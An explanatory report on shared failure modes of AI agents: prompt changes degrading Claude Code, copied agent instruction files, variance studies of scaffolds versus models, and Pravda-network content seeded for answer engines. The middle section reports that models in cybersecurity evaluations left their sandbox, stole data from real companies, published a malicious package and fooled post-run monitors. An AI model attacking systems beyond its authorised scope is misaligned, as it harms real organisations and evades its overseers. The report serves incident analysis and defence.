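| Deletion of old reasoning, with a bug | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The changes degraded Claude Code, the office agent Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, which outside developers use to build agents. They did not affect Anthropic's API, which gives developers direct access to the same models.

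The first change lowered the default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the screen appeared frozen. Anthropic chose medium because the model was much faster and only slightly less capable at that setting in its tests. A dialog box explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find.

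The second change was meant to save users money when they returned to a session after more than an hour. The model's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made its earlier edits. Anthropic intended to delete the older reasoning once, when the session resumed, but a bug made Claude Code keep deleting it at every later turn. The agent continued working with less and less of that record, and users found it forgetful, repetitive and odd in its choice of tools. The deletions also disrupted the prompt cache, much as LiteLLM's fault did in July, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

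The third was a change of text. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so Anthropic added limits of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task required more. In combination with other prompt changes, this made the agent worse at coding. On one evaluation the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 fell by 3%. Anthropic had added the line because of a habit of Opus 4.7, but the older models received it as well. A developer who had one of these models write code and another check it would have had both working under the same harmful limit. (They are all Anthropic models, so this says little about how GPT or Gemini would have responded.)

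### Why testing missed the changes

Anthropic had tested the length limits for several weeks and found no loss of quality in the evaluations it ran. It found the 3% drop only later, when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. A drop that small is hard to detect. Anthropic did not publish the scores, but suppose the share of tasks solved fell from 80% to 77%. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a tester would need about 2,900 tasks with each prompt to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Running the same tasks under both prompts would reduce that number. A single developer would see only three more failures per hundred tasks.

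The deletion bug had a larger effect on the sessions it reached, but it appeared only in those that had been idle. Two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce, and some staff were using a different version from the public one. The code had passed several human and automated reviews. When Anthropic later repeated the automated review with the other repositories needed to understand the change, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Using a different model helped, but that model also had code that the original reviewers may have lacked.

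Each change started on a different date and affected different users, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. Willison (2026) observed that the complaints were based on real problems.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. It also plans to release changes gradually if they might make the agent less capable. Gradual release, which Hammond and colleagues recommend for agents in general, limits how many users a bad line can reach and leaves some users on the old prompt for comparison.

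### Instructions that developers copy

xAI and Anthropic each controlled the prompt that had caused the trouble, so they could withdraw it from everyone. No company has that control over the instructions that developers write for their own coding agents. They usually keep these in a file inside the repository, the folder that holds a project's code, and the agent reads the file when it starts a task. AGENTS.md is an open format that many agents support. CLAUDE.md is Claude Code's own format, and Cursor uses rules files. If a hundred projects copy a bad instruction, somebody has to correct it a hundred times, as with the code that inference servers copied from one another.

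Jiang and Nam (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, examined Cursor rule files from 401 repositories and found that 28.7% of the lines were exact duplicates. Some duplicates came from public template collections, others from similar projects or from the documentation of packages the project used. One project had copied a line requiring version 3 of the trigger.dev development kit from trigger.dev's own repository. If trigger.dev dropped that version, the copy would keep requiring it until someone edited the file.

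The largest study, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026), gives a much lower figure. It checked 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories in October 2026 and found that 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file. Only 3.4% of the projects with such a file shared a paragraph word for word with the files of at least two other owners, and in 1.0% the whole file was nearly identical to another owner's. The most specific example of copied advice, a set of behavioural guidelines for coding agents, appeared in 32 of 5,998 projects.

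These results are largely compatible. Jiang and Nam counted every identical line, including short ones such as "use TypeScript" that two developers could easily write independently. A few repositories with many duplicates also raised the overall share. The average was 16.3% in repositories that were not complete copies. Zarzycki ignored shared passages of fewer than 80 characters, so that count misses short copied rules. It also misses paraphrases. Zarzycki's 3.4% is the better guide to how many projects would inherit a flawed passage, at least among popular projects.

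Developers can also get the same text from a program. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both have a command that drafts the file, and Zarzycki found signs of such commands in 15.8% of the projects. The evidence was usually the opening line that Claude Code's command inserts, so the rest of the text may differ between files. The share was highest among the least popular projects, at 17.1%, and may be higher still among projects not popular enough for the census. Some frameworks also add text to the files. Next.js, a web framework, had added a warning to 44 of them that its interfaces might differ from those in the model's training data.

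Sharing within a single repository is much more common. Of the 2,388 projects with both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, 1,722 used one file only to point the agent to the other. Since September 2026, Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md where there is no CLAUDE.md. A team that has Codex write code and Claude Code review it will therefore often give both agents the same instructions, including any mistakes.

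A copied mistake lasts longer if nobody edits the file, and estimates of how often people edit these files vary widely. Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*, found that 67.3% of files in Cursor's older format had not changed since their creation, but in Zarzycki's census, developers had edited the instructions in 81.8% of projects. Shanto (2026) reported an intermediate figure in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, where 40.4% of the files analysed had only one recorded modification. The samples differ in format and popularity, and an edit may not change the faulty line.

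### Security rules

Little of the text in these instruction files is about security. Jiang and Nam found security guidance in 34% of repositories but in only 2% of lines, and Sun and colleagues found that it made up 3.0% of the content they classified in the older Cursor format. Zarzycki estimates that 28% of AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files contain security instructions, after correcting for a language model's overuse of the label.

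Most of those instructions depend on the model to obey them. Claude Code also has built-in controls that block an action whatever the model decides, and Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, checked how many written rules such a control could enforce. Of 870 security rules from 481 public CLAUDE.md files, only about 4% to 16% had a matching control, depending on how strictly one defined a match. A developer can block the command in "Do not run rails credentials". But no built-in control can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because none of them can look for secrets in the code that the agent is about to save. (The method of finding rules missed about a third of them, so the range applies only to those it caught.)

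Someone who copies such a file gets its text but not any scanner or permission settings that protected the original project. Omissions from the file can also matter. Yan cites earlier work in which removing one sentence that stated a task's scope raised an agent's rate of out-of-scope actions from zero to 17.1%. If a popular template omitted a sentence like that, every project that relied on it would have the same gap.

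### Do the files change what agents do?

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested instruction files on four combinations of agent and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. The agents attempted 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written instruction files, once with the developers' file, once with a model-generated file and once with no file. They also attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench, an established set of programming problems, with and without generated files.

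The agents generally followed the instruction files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. That comparison exaggerates the file's effect, since a project whose file mentions uv is probably also set up to use it. But the agents also ran more tests and searched more files in the same repository with an instruction file than without one.

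The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and the generated files lowered it slightly, but either result could be due to chance. Generated files raised the cost by 20% to 23%, and developers' files by up to 19%. The effects varied by model. GPT-5.1 mini, for example, wasted steps looking for the instruction file and rereading it, although the text was already in its input.

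Because agents on several models followed the same files, a harmful instruction could plausibly mislead all of them. Other evidence suggests that the files' exact content matters less than this implies. Zarzycki describes the results of the controlled experiments, including Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), as mixed, and cites one experiment in which random rules helped agents as much as carefully chosen ones. If that holds generally, many copied mistakes may make little difference.

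None of these studies traces a faulty instruction from one project to another and shows that agents in both failed in the same way. The duplicate counts come from public repositories, and a company that uses one template for all its private projects could have far more sharing than they suggest. A repository may also contain an instruction file without anyone running an agent there. Gloaguen and colleagues came closest to testing the effect, but they used files meant to help. An experiment on shared failure would put the same plausible mistake into the instruction files of many repositories and run agents built on different companies' models with and without it.

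## Different models in the same scaffold

Agents on several companies' models followed the same instruction files, but these files are only a small part of what surrounds a model, which also includes the rest of the scaffold and the machines on which its tools run. In 2026, models from four companies went wrong in similar ways on machines that one contractor had set up. This case shows that different models can fail alike, but not how often a shared scaffold is the reason. Two large studies provide better evidence on that because they compared thousands of runs that combined different models with different scaffolds.

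### Four developers and one contractor

Irregular is a security company that tests new AI models for their developers. In its capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into simulated machines and find a hidden piece of information. Some of these simulations had an internet connection they were not supposed to have, and in a small number of runs models entered the systems of real organisations.

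| Developer | Public statement | Model | Outside systems entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July, extended later | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, an internal model, an early version of Opus 4.6 | Three organisations in the first three incidents, more in the fourth |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Not named | One website |
| Meta | 5 August | Muse Spark 1.1, according to press reports | One service |
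| Google | 18 September | A Gemini model, but not the newest | Three companies |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the most detailed of the first statements. In one exercise, Irregular had invented a company whose name matched a real website's address. In four runs, Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead and took data from it. In another exercise, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. In a third, an internal research model entered a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

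The same coincidence of names led an OpenAI model to attack a real website, according to OpenAI (2026). This was separate from the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment. Google's case also involved a matching name. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article, says that Gemini entered one real company's system in May, and that in two other runs its searches for the fictional company led it into two more real companies' systems.

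Meta gave less detail. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* quotes the company's statement that its model exploited a vulnerability in another company's service after a misconfiguration by Irregular gave the model internet access. Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

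### What the four developers had in common

All four developers' models had an unintended internet connection. Anthropic and OpenAI also say that their models were told there was no connection, so a model that came across a real company had some reason to think it was part of the exercise. Both companies had reduced the usual safeguards because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. The invented company name appears in the accounts of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

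None of the companies says that the models ran in the same scaffold. Irregular supplied the simulated network and the scenario, but Anthropic describes the prompt that denied internet access as its own, and each developer may have used its own loop and tool definitions. The incidents are so far evidence about a shared environment, the machines and networks that an agent's tools act on. An unnoticed internet connection, like a false web page, can mislead an agent in any scaffold.

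Irregular and Anthropic disagree about how many incidents there were. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario" and says the disclosures are not materially separate. Anthropic says each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the open connection affected several scenarios and the matching name only one. Woodward, a critic quoted in The Record, rightly objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The root cause was the open connection, and the coupling factor was that four competing developers had hired the same contractor.

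Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, treats the incidents as a supplier-management problem caused by one misconfigured test environment, rather than as four labs losing control of four models, which would be a matter of capability. The article also places all the incidents in May, in the same tests. That fits Google's account but not Anthropic's, whose earliest known incident was in January.

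Nobody noticed the pattern for months. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and on 27 July it told Irregular what it had found. Irregular notified OpenAI two days later and Google at the end of the month. Meta also learned of its incident from Irregular. Google made no public statement until The Wall Street Journal contacted it in September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Google had until then been one of the only AI labs without a disclosed lapse. Each developer could search its own runs, but only Irregular could see that runs from different developers had gone wrong in the same way.

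These failures were also rare. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's July review found six in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. But Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, and does not say how many of those runs had an open connection. If only a few thousand did, the failure rate in those runs was much higher.

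Unlike the shared cause in the beta-factor model, the open connection did not make every model fail each time, and most runs stayed inside the simulation. Two different models given the same exercise would seldom both have left the simulation unless something about the exercise, such as a target neither could reach, led both to look elsewhere.

According to Semafor, Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests. It also plans to check its invented names against real domains before each run, because someone may register a matching domain after a scenario is written.

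### How much depended on the model

Irregular does not think the incidents show much about any particular model, because the real site was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken into it. In July, Anthropic also considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It changed its mind after a longer investigation, and said in a later alignment assessment that it had relied too heavily on Claude's statements that everything was simulated. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task.

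In some experiments, Anthropic restarted a model partway through its original run and changed what it could see. Mythos 5 generally carried on even when the changes made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue if there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model had stopped on its own in the original incident but carried on in most of the repeated runs, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

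That result is a reason to be cautious about Google's case. Google said that Gemini stopped each time it recognised a real company, and credited its safety measures. But there were only three such runs, and the model might have behaved differently if Google had repeated them.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise and gave it to several models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. All three are Claude models, and Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts what they would do on the real internet. Even so, the experiment is better evidence of the effect of changing the model than the incidents are, because the models all faced the same exercise.

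The connection and the models' behaviour both contributed to Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic believes that isolating the environments as intended would have prevented all of them. A better model would only have made them less likely.

Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated, but they caught the other incidents they were tested on.

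In a separate case in July, models from two developers went outside the bounds of a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to OpenAI, the institute identified 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another lab's models. OpenAI does not say how many runs each model had, so these counts do not show that GPT-5.6 Sol was safer. In one event, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that the other lab's agent had left in public view, so this shared failure also included a small cascade.

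Anthropic suggests that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if its prompt had stated which systems were in scope. The institute's prompt did name the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but it did not specify what they could do on the open internet. Partial instructions about scope were evidently not enough for either developer's models.

### Separating the scaffold from the model

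To find out how much a scaffold contributes in ordinary use, researchers need to test many models in many scaffolds on the same tasks. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents maintained at Princeton University. The runs covered 54 models, 13 scaffolds and 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks, which ranged from browsing websites to reproducing the results of scientific papers. Each run counted as a success or a failure.

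Hardy and colleagues used a variance decomposition, a statistical method that divides the differences between results among their possible sources. For a single benchmark, their model is

log-odds of success = average + task + model + scaffold + (task × model) + (task × scaffold) + (model × scaffold)

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability, with 0 corresponding to a 50% chance of success, +1 to about 73% and −1 to about 27%. The task term is negative for a task that most agents find hard, and the model and scaffold terms are positive for models and scaffolds that generally do well. Each term in brackets is for an effect specific to one combination, such as a model being unusually bad at one task. The researchers estimated how widely each term varies. They also fitted a larger version to all nine benchmarks together, with extra terms for differences between benchmarks.

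The task × scaffold term is the one that measures shared failure. Suppose the chemistry laboratory tries three models in each of two scaffolds. The first scaffold cannot read scanned documents, so all three models fail whenever a solvent's safety sheet is a scan. The second cuts off the last rows of long tables, so they all fail when the hazard class is at the bottom of one. If scans and long tables are equally common, the two scaffolds have the same average score, and a manager who compares the averages will conclude that the choice does not matter. But three models in the first scaffold will fail together on every scan, and moving one to the second scaffold would prevent that.

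A low average score does not necessarily mean that models fail together more often than chance would predict. A scaffold might make every model slightly less reliable on every task, with the failures occurring at random.

In the pooled analysis, the standard deviation was 1.03 for the task × scaffold term and 0.88 for the task × model term. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that the scaffold causes more of this task-by-task variation than the model, which is suggestive but well short of certain. The average effects were about equal, with standard deviations of 0.79 for scaffolds and 0.78 for models, but the scaffold figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 1.74.

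These estimates give a rough forecast of joint failures. Squaring the standard deviations gives variances, which can be added. Across the tasks in a benchmark, an agent's results have a variance of about 5.8 from the general difficulty of the tasks, 1.06 from the task × scaffold term, 0.77 from the task × model term and 3.29 from chance and anything else the analysis cannot separate, for a total of about 10.9. Two agents with different models and different scaffolds share only the variance from general task difficulty, so their results have a correlation of 5.8/10.9, or 0.53. The correlation rises to 0.63 if they have the same scaffold, because they also share the 1.06. It is 0.60 if they have the same model but different scaffolds.

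Now suppose that each agent fails half its tasks, and that the variation roughly follows a bell curve.

| What the two agents share | Correlation | Tasks on which both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with failures independent | 0 | 25% |
| The tasks only | 0.53 | 34% |
| The tasks and the model | 0.60 | 35% |
| The tasks and the scaffold | 0.63 | 36% |

On these figures, two agents would both fail on 25% of tasks by chance alone. Because some tasks are hard for every agent, the rate rises by about nine percentage points. A shared scaffold adds about two more, and a shared model slightly less. Some of those nine points may come from shared causes outside the scaffold, such as a wrong answer key or a misleading website that every agent had to visit. The two points for a shared scaffold are an average across scaffolds that mostly worked as intended. A scaffold with a serious defect could add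 far more on the tasks the defect affects.

### Inter-scaffold reliability

Hardy and colleagues also asked whether two scaffolds would rank the same models in the same order. They call their measure inter-scaffold reliability:

(M + TM/n) / (M + TM/n + MS + E/n)

M is the variance between models, TM the task × model variance, MS the model × scaffold variance, E the remaining variance, and n the number of tasks. The result is close to 1 if the models differ a lot and keep those differences when the scaffold changes, and close to 0 if changing the scaffold changes the models' ranking.

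It ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on live websites, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where they reproduce published results from a paper's code and data. The Online-Mind2Web figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577, because it rests on 13 models in two scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the benchmark's model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153, because the main uncertainty comes from having so few scaffolds.

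Inter-scaffold reliability falls when a scaffold helps some models and hinders others, so a low value suggests that models sharing a scaffold respond to it differently rather than fail together. The formula omits the task × scaffold variance because a fault that hits every model on the same task leaves their order unchanged. A benchmark could therefore have a reliability of nearly 1 even if every model in one scaffold failed on every scanned document. The measure is useful for choosing a model, but a laboratory that wants to know whether its agents will fail together needs the task × scaffold variance.

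The estimates of that variance may be unreliable. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appeared in just one benchmark. Most comparisons were between a general-purpose scaffold and one designed for that benchmark, which probably differ more than two scaffolds a company would choose between. Hardy and colleagues also counted the same model at different reasoning settings as separate models. If two settings of GPT-5 fail on the same task in the same scaffold because they have the same weights, the analysis may attribute some of that shared failure to the scaffold.

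### A study in which the scaffold hardly mattered

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, came to a very different conclusion. They ran more than 25,000 trials of agents on scientific tasks in eight fields, including simulating molecules and identifying the ions in a solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open model GPT-OSS-120b. Each model ran in two scaffolds. One used structured tool calls, and the other was based on ReAct, a common pattern in which the model alternates between reasoning and actions.

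The researchers first gave the models separate test questions to estimate their knowledge and reasoning ability in each field. They then used those estimates, along with the field, the scope of the task, the scaffold and a verbosity setting, to predict whether an agent would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that their statistical model explained, and the combination of field and scope for 30.1%. The scaffold accounted for 1.5%. (The study's abstract attributes the 41.4% to the base model, but it is really the share for one estimated ability, which can differ between fields for the same model.)

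Much of the disagreement with Hardy and colleagues probably arises because the two studies measured different things. The 1.5% is how much the choice of scaffold alone helps predict success. The two flawed scaffolds in the example have the same average score, so the scaffold alone would explain nothing, even though it determined which tasks failed. A small share is therefore compatible with a large task × scaffold effect.

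Ríos-García's two scaffolds were also much more alike than those in the leaderboard data, since both ran a simple loop around the same standardised tools. If one of those tools had returned wrong measurements, agents in both scaffolds would have received them, and the analysis would have attributed the result to a difficult field rather than a bad scaffold. In the leaderboard data, a specialised scaffold could have different tools and prompts from the general one, so it had more opportunity to change which tasks its models solved.

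The share of variance attributed to models also depends on which models a study includes. Ríos-García and colleagues compared an August 2024 version of GPT-4o with a September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the field with the largest gap, the strongest and weakest models were more than five standard units apart in reasoning ability, and almost any scaffold would look unimportant next to a difference that large. An organisation choosing among several leading models from the same month will see smaller differences between them, so the scaffold will account for a larger share of the variance.

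Ríos-García and colleagues found similar weaknesses in all three models and both scaffolds. In 68% of runs, the agent gathered evidence and then ignored it, and in 71% it never revised a belief. The pattern of reasoning was much the same regardless of the model or what the task required. Agents can therefore share weaknesses without sharing a scaffold, perhaps because developers train their models in similar ways. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, also labelled the reasoning steps. If it tends to overlook a certain kind of reasoning, that would distort the results for every model in the same direction.

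They also tested the effect of shared starting material by inserting part of an earlier run into the agent's conversation before some runs. In fields where the agent mainly had to follow a procedure, one or two steps from a successful run improved the results, while steps from a failed run made little difference. This suggests that models can sometimes recover from a shared bad start. But an earlier failure may be easier to recognise than a plausible mistake in a tool description.

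### A direct test of joint failures

Hardy and colleagues' data record only whether each agent succeeded. The strict definition of common-mode failure requires agents to give the same wrong answer, and the data cannot show whether two agents that failed on the same task did that. For example, one agent might have run out of time while the other returned the wrong hazard class.

The task-by-task results are public, so anyone could start by counting how often two models fail the same tasks when they share a scaffold and when they don't. A better experiment would take models from at least three developers and run each one on every task in each of several general-purpose scaffolds. It would repeat each combination, which the leaderboard rarely does, to separate chance failures from consistent ones. It would also keep the agents' answers so that researchers could count matching errors.

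Naturally occurring differences may be too small to study efficiently. If a shared scaffold raises the rate of joint failure from 34% to 36%, researchers would need about 8,900 tasks in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. They could instead plant a known fault in one scaffold, for example by removing the last rows of every table. If models from different developers then report the same wrong hazard class, the scaffold has caused a common-mode failure. If some of them detect that the table is incomplete and look elsewhere, using different models provides protection.

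Bhardwaj and colleagues found that failures became less closely linked when the second of two agents ran on a different model. Repeating their test with the same model but a different scaffold could show which change weakens the link more.

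## The Pravda network: political content published for answer engines to find

Two agents with different models and scaffolds can still read the same web page. This happens easily with answer engines, which search the web and have a model write an answer from the results, as ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity do when they look something up. Someone who wants many answer engines to repeat a claim can publish it where their searches will find it, a practice known as seeding, without breaking into any of them.

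The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material. (It is separate from the old Soviet newspaper and from the site Pravda.ru.)

### The sites and their operator

Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and called it Portal Kombat. It traced the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea owned by web developer Yevgeny Shevchenko. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) identifies a Crimean news site as the earliest version of the network.

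NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, counted 150 sites in the Pravda network in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The sites target 49 countries in dozens of languages. About 40 publish in Russian for particular Ukrainian cities and regions, and about 70 target the rest of Europe, in languages that include Irish and Finnish. Others target countries such as Niger and Japan, or cover a theme such as NATO or Donald Trump.

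The Pravda network's sites copy their articles from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR, found that 80% of the sources for the network's German site were channels on the messaging app Telegram. Some channels belonged to state media such as RT, and others had names like "Lame Duck".

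The usual figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles in 2024, is an estimate. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, counted an average of about 10,000 articles a day in a sample that left out some of the busiest sites. PULSE-Z reports a lower estimate for 2024 from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), about 6,000 a day, rising later to as many as 23,000. Output also varies between sites. The German site has published more than 800,000 articles in three years, an average of about 700 a day, but by June 2026 it was publishing only about 100 a day.

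Hardly anyone reads the Pravda network's sites. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, according to traffic data cited by NewsGuard, and the network's accounts on X had an average of 23 followers. The American Sunlight Project suspected that the articles were meant for machines and coined the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with material so that large language models will repeat it.

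### Training data and live search

One way the articles could affect a chatbot's answers is through its training data. Developers train models on enormous collections of web text, which may include the network's pages or other pages that rely on them. DFRLab found that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly cited the sites, and Wikipedia is one of the most popular sources of training text. Developers can filter out such material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded the network's domains, along with others sanctioned under EU law.

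A model with live search can repeat a false claim it never learned in training, because retrieval adds the page containing the claim to its input when the user asks the question. Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, calls this "RAG poisoning", where RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, or answering from retrieved documents. It can work as soon as a search engine has indexed the page.

Most of the direct evidence concerns live search. In NewsGuard's test, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its results on 6 March. That is far too short a time to train and release a new model. The audits mostly tested chatbots that could search, so they provide little evidence about what the models had learned in training.

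### Questions with few good answers

A data void is a search topic with few or no reliable results. Researchers first used the term for ordinary search engines, where someone could fill the void with their own pages and so control what people found.

In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) had researchers ask two models whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. Russian state-aligned sites said it had. According to GDI, it had not, and there was no mainstream coverage, because newspapers seldom report that a village has not changed hands. The search therefore returned pages that made the claim and few or none that denied it. In one run, Mistral Large answered "Yes". Claude Sonnet 5 also repeated the claim but warned that every report it had found came from Russian state media.

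Even when thousands of better pages cover the same topic as a seeded page, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, a chatbot may not use many of them. According to an earlier entry in NewsGuard's *Reports*, 67% of top news sites ask AI chatbots not to use their pages, so a chatbot may miss a correction that a person could find in seconds.

Voids can also close. In November 2025 a writer at the University of Technology Sydney asked ChatGPT and Copilot two of NewsGuard's questions again. UTS (2025) reports that both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checks. The test was small and informal, but it illustrates a problem for auditors. Once they publicise a false claim, reliable pages about it appear, and the same question becomes easier for chatbots to answer correctly.

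### Three audits from 2025

NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three versions of each question. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their responses.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, 2025). They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites.

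*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an ISD study, recorded whether ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek cited sources attributed to the Russian state when asked in five languages about five subjects related to the war. It did not score the accuracy of the answers.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues | Maristany de las Casas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Responses | 450 | 416 | 300 |
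| Repeated a false claim | 34% | 5% | Not measured |
| Cited the Pravda network | 12% | 8% | Two links in all |
| Cited any Russian state-attributed source | Not reported | Not reported | 18% |

NewsGuard and Alyukov's team found that chatbots cited the network at fairly similar rates. They disagreed mainly about how often chatbots endorsed its claims, and much of that difference comes from how they worded the questions and scored the answers.

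A third of NewsGuard's prompts were written as if by a "malign actor" trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Another third assumed that the claim was true. For example, NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots gave reasons for the ban, which never happened. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and none of their chatbots cited a Pravda site in reply. Wording may not fully explain the difference, because they tested fewer products and did so in late April, after NewsGuard had published. But Maristany de las Casas found that wording had a large effect within a single audit. Chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of responses to neutral questions, 18% of responses to slanted questions, and 24% of responses when the user demanded evidence for a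 pro-Russian view.

Audit results also depend on how responses are scored. NewsGuard counted a response as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, whereas Alyukov's team counted only responses that confirmed the claim. GDI's results show how much scoring can affect a comparison between models. Claude and Mistral repeated contested or false claims in almost the same share of answers, 70% and 71%, but Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of those answers and Claude in 28%. As a share of all answers, that is about 34% for Mistral and 20% for Claude.

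Language seemed to matter little in ISD's audit. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 12 of 60 responses each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German, a difference that could easily be chance. The sources cited in Spanish and Italian answers were mostly in English, so someone planting content may not need to translate it. Local subjects may be a bigger weakness than small languages. Centrum.cz describes a journalist at the Estonian newspaper *Postimees* who asked ChatGPT about pro-Russian figures in Estonia and repeatedly got answers that cited the Russian state agency TASS.

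### How much of the error came from the network

Both audits that counted false answers include reasons not to blame the Pravda network for all of them. NewsGuard's 34% comes to 151 responses. Only 56 responses, false or not, linked to a Pravda article containing a false claim, so at least 95 of the 151 had no such link. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources and may have used the articles without showing it, but it is still unclear how many of the errors would have happened without the network. The claims also circulated on the sites and channels that the network copies. In July 2024, NewsGuard found almost the same rate, 32%, using claims from a different Russian operation, so the figure may reflect its style of questioning as much as the reach of any one network.

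In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, the chatbot that made the most errors was not the one that cited the network. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 responses that supported a false claim, and it never cited a Pravda site. Copilot accounted for 28 of the 34 responses that did cite one, usually while casting doubt on the claim. Across all the chatbots, only four responses used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. (A citation can still mislead. Ten of the other 30 responses presented the Pravda article as one side of "conflicting reports".)

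### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of successful grooming. They argue that if flooding the web had worked, chatbots should cite the network on a wide range of questions. Instead, the chatbots cited it only on narrow questions for which better sources were scarce, and never on the three general questions. They acknowledge that someone could deliberately target data voids, but think the network is unlikely to be doing so because it copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, whether or not Western media have covered the same story.

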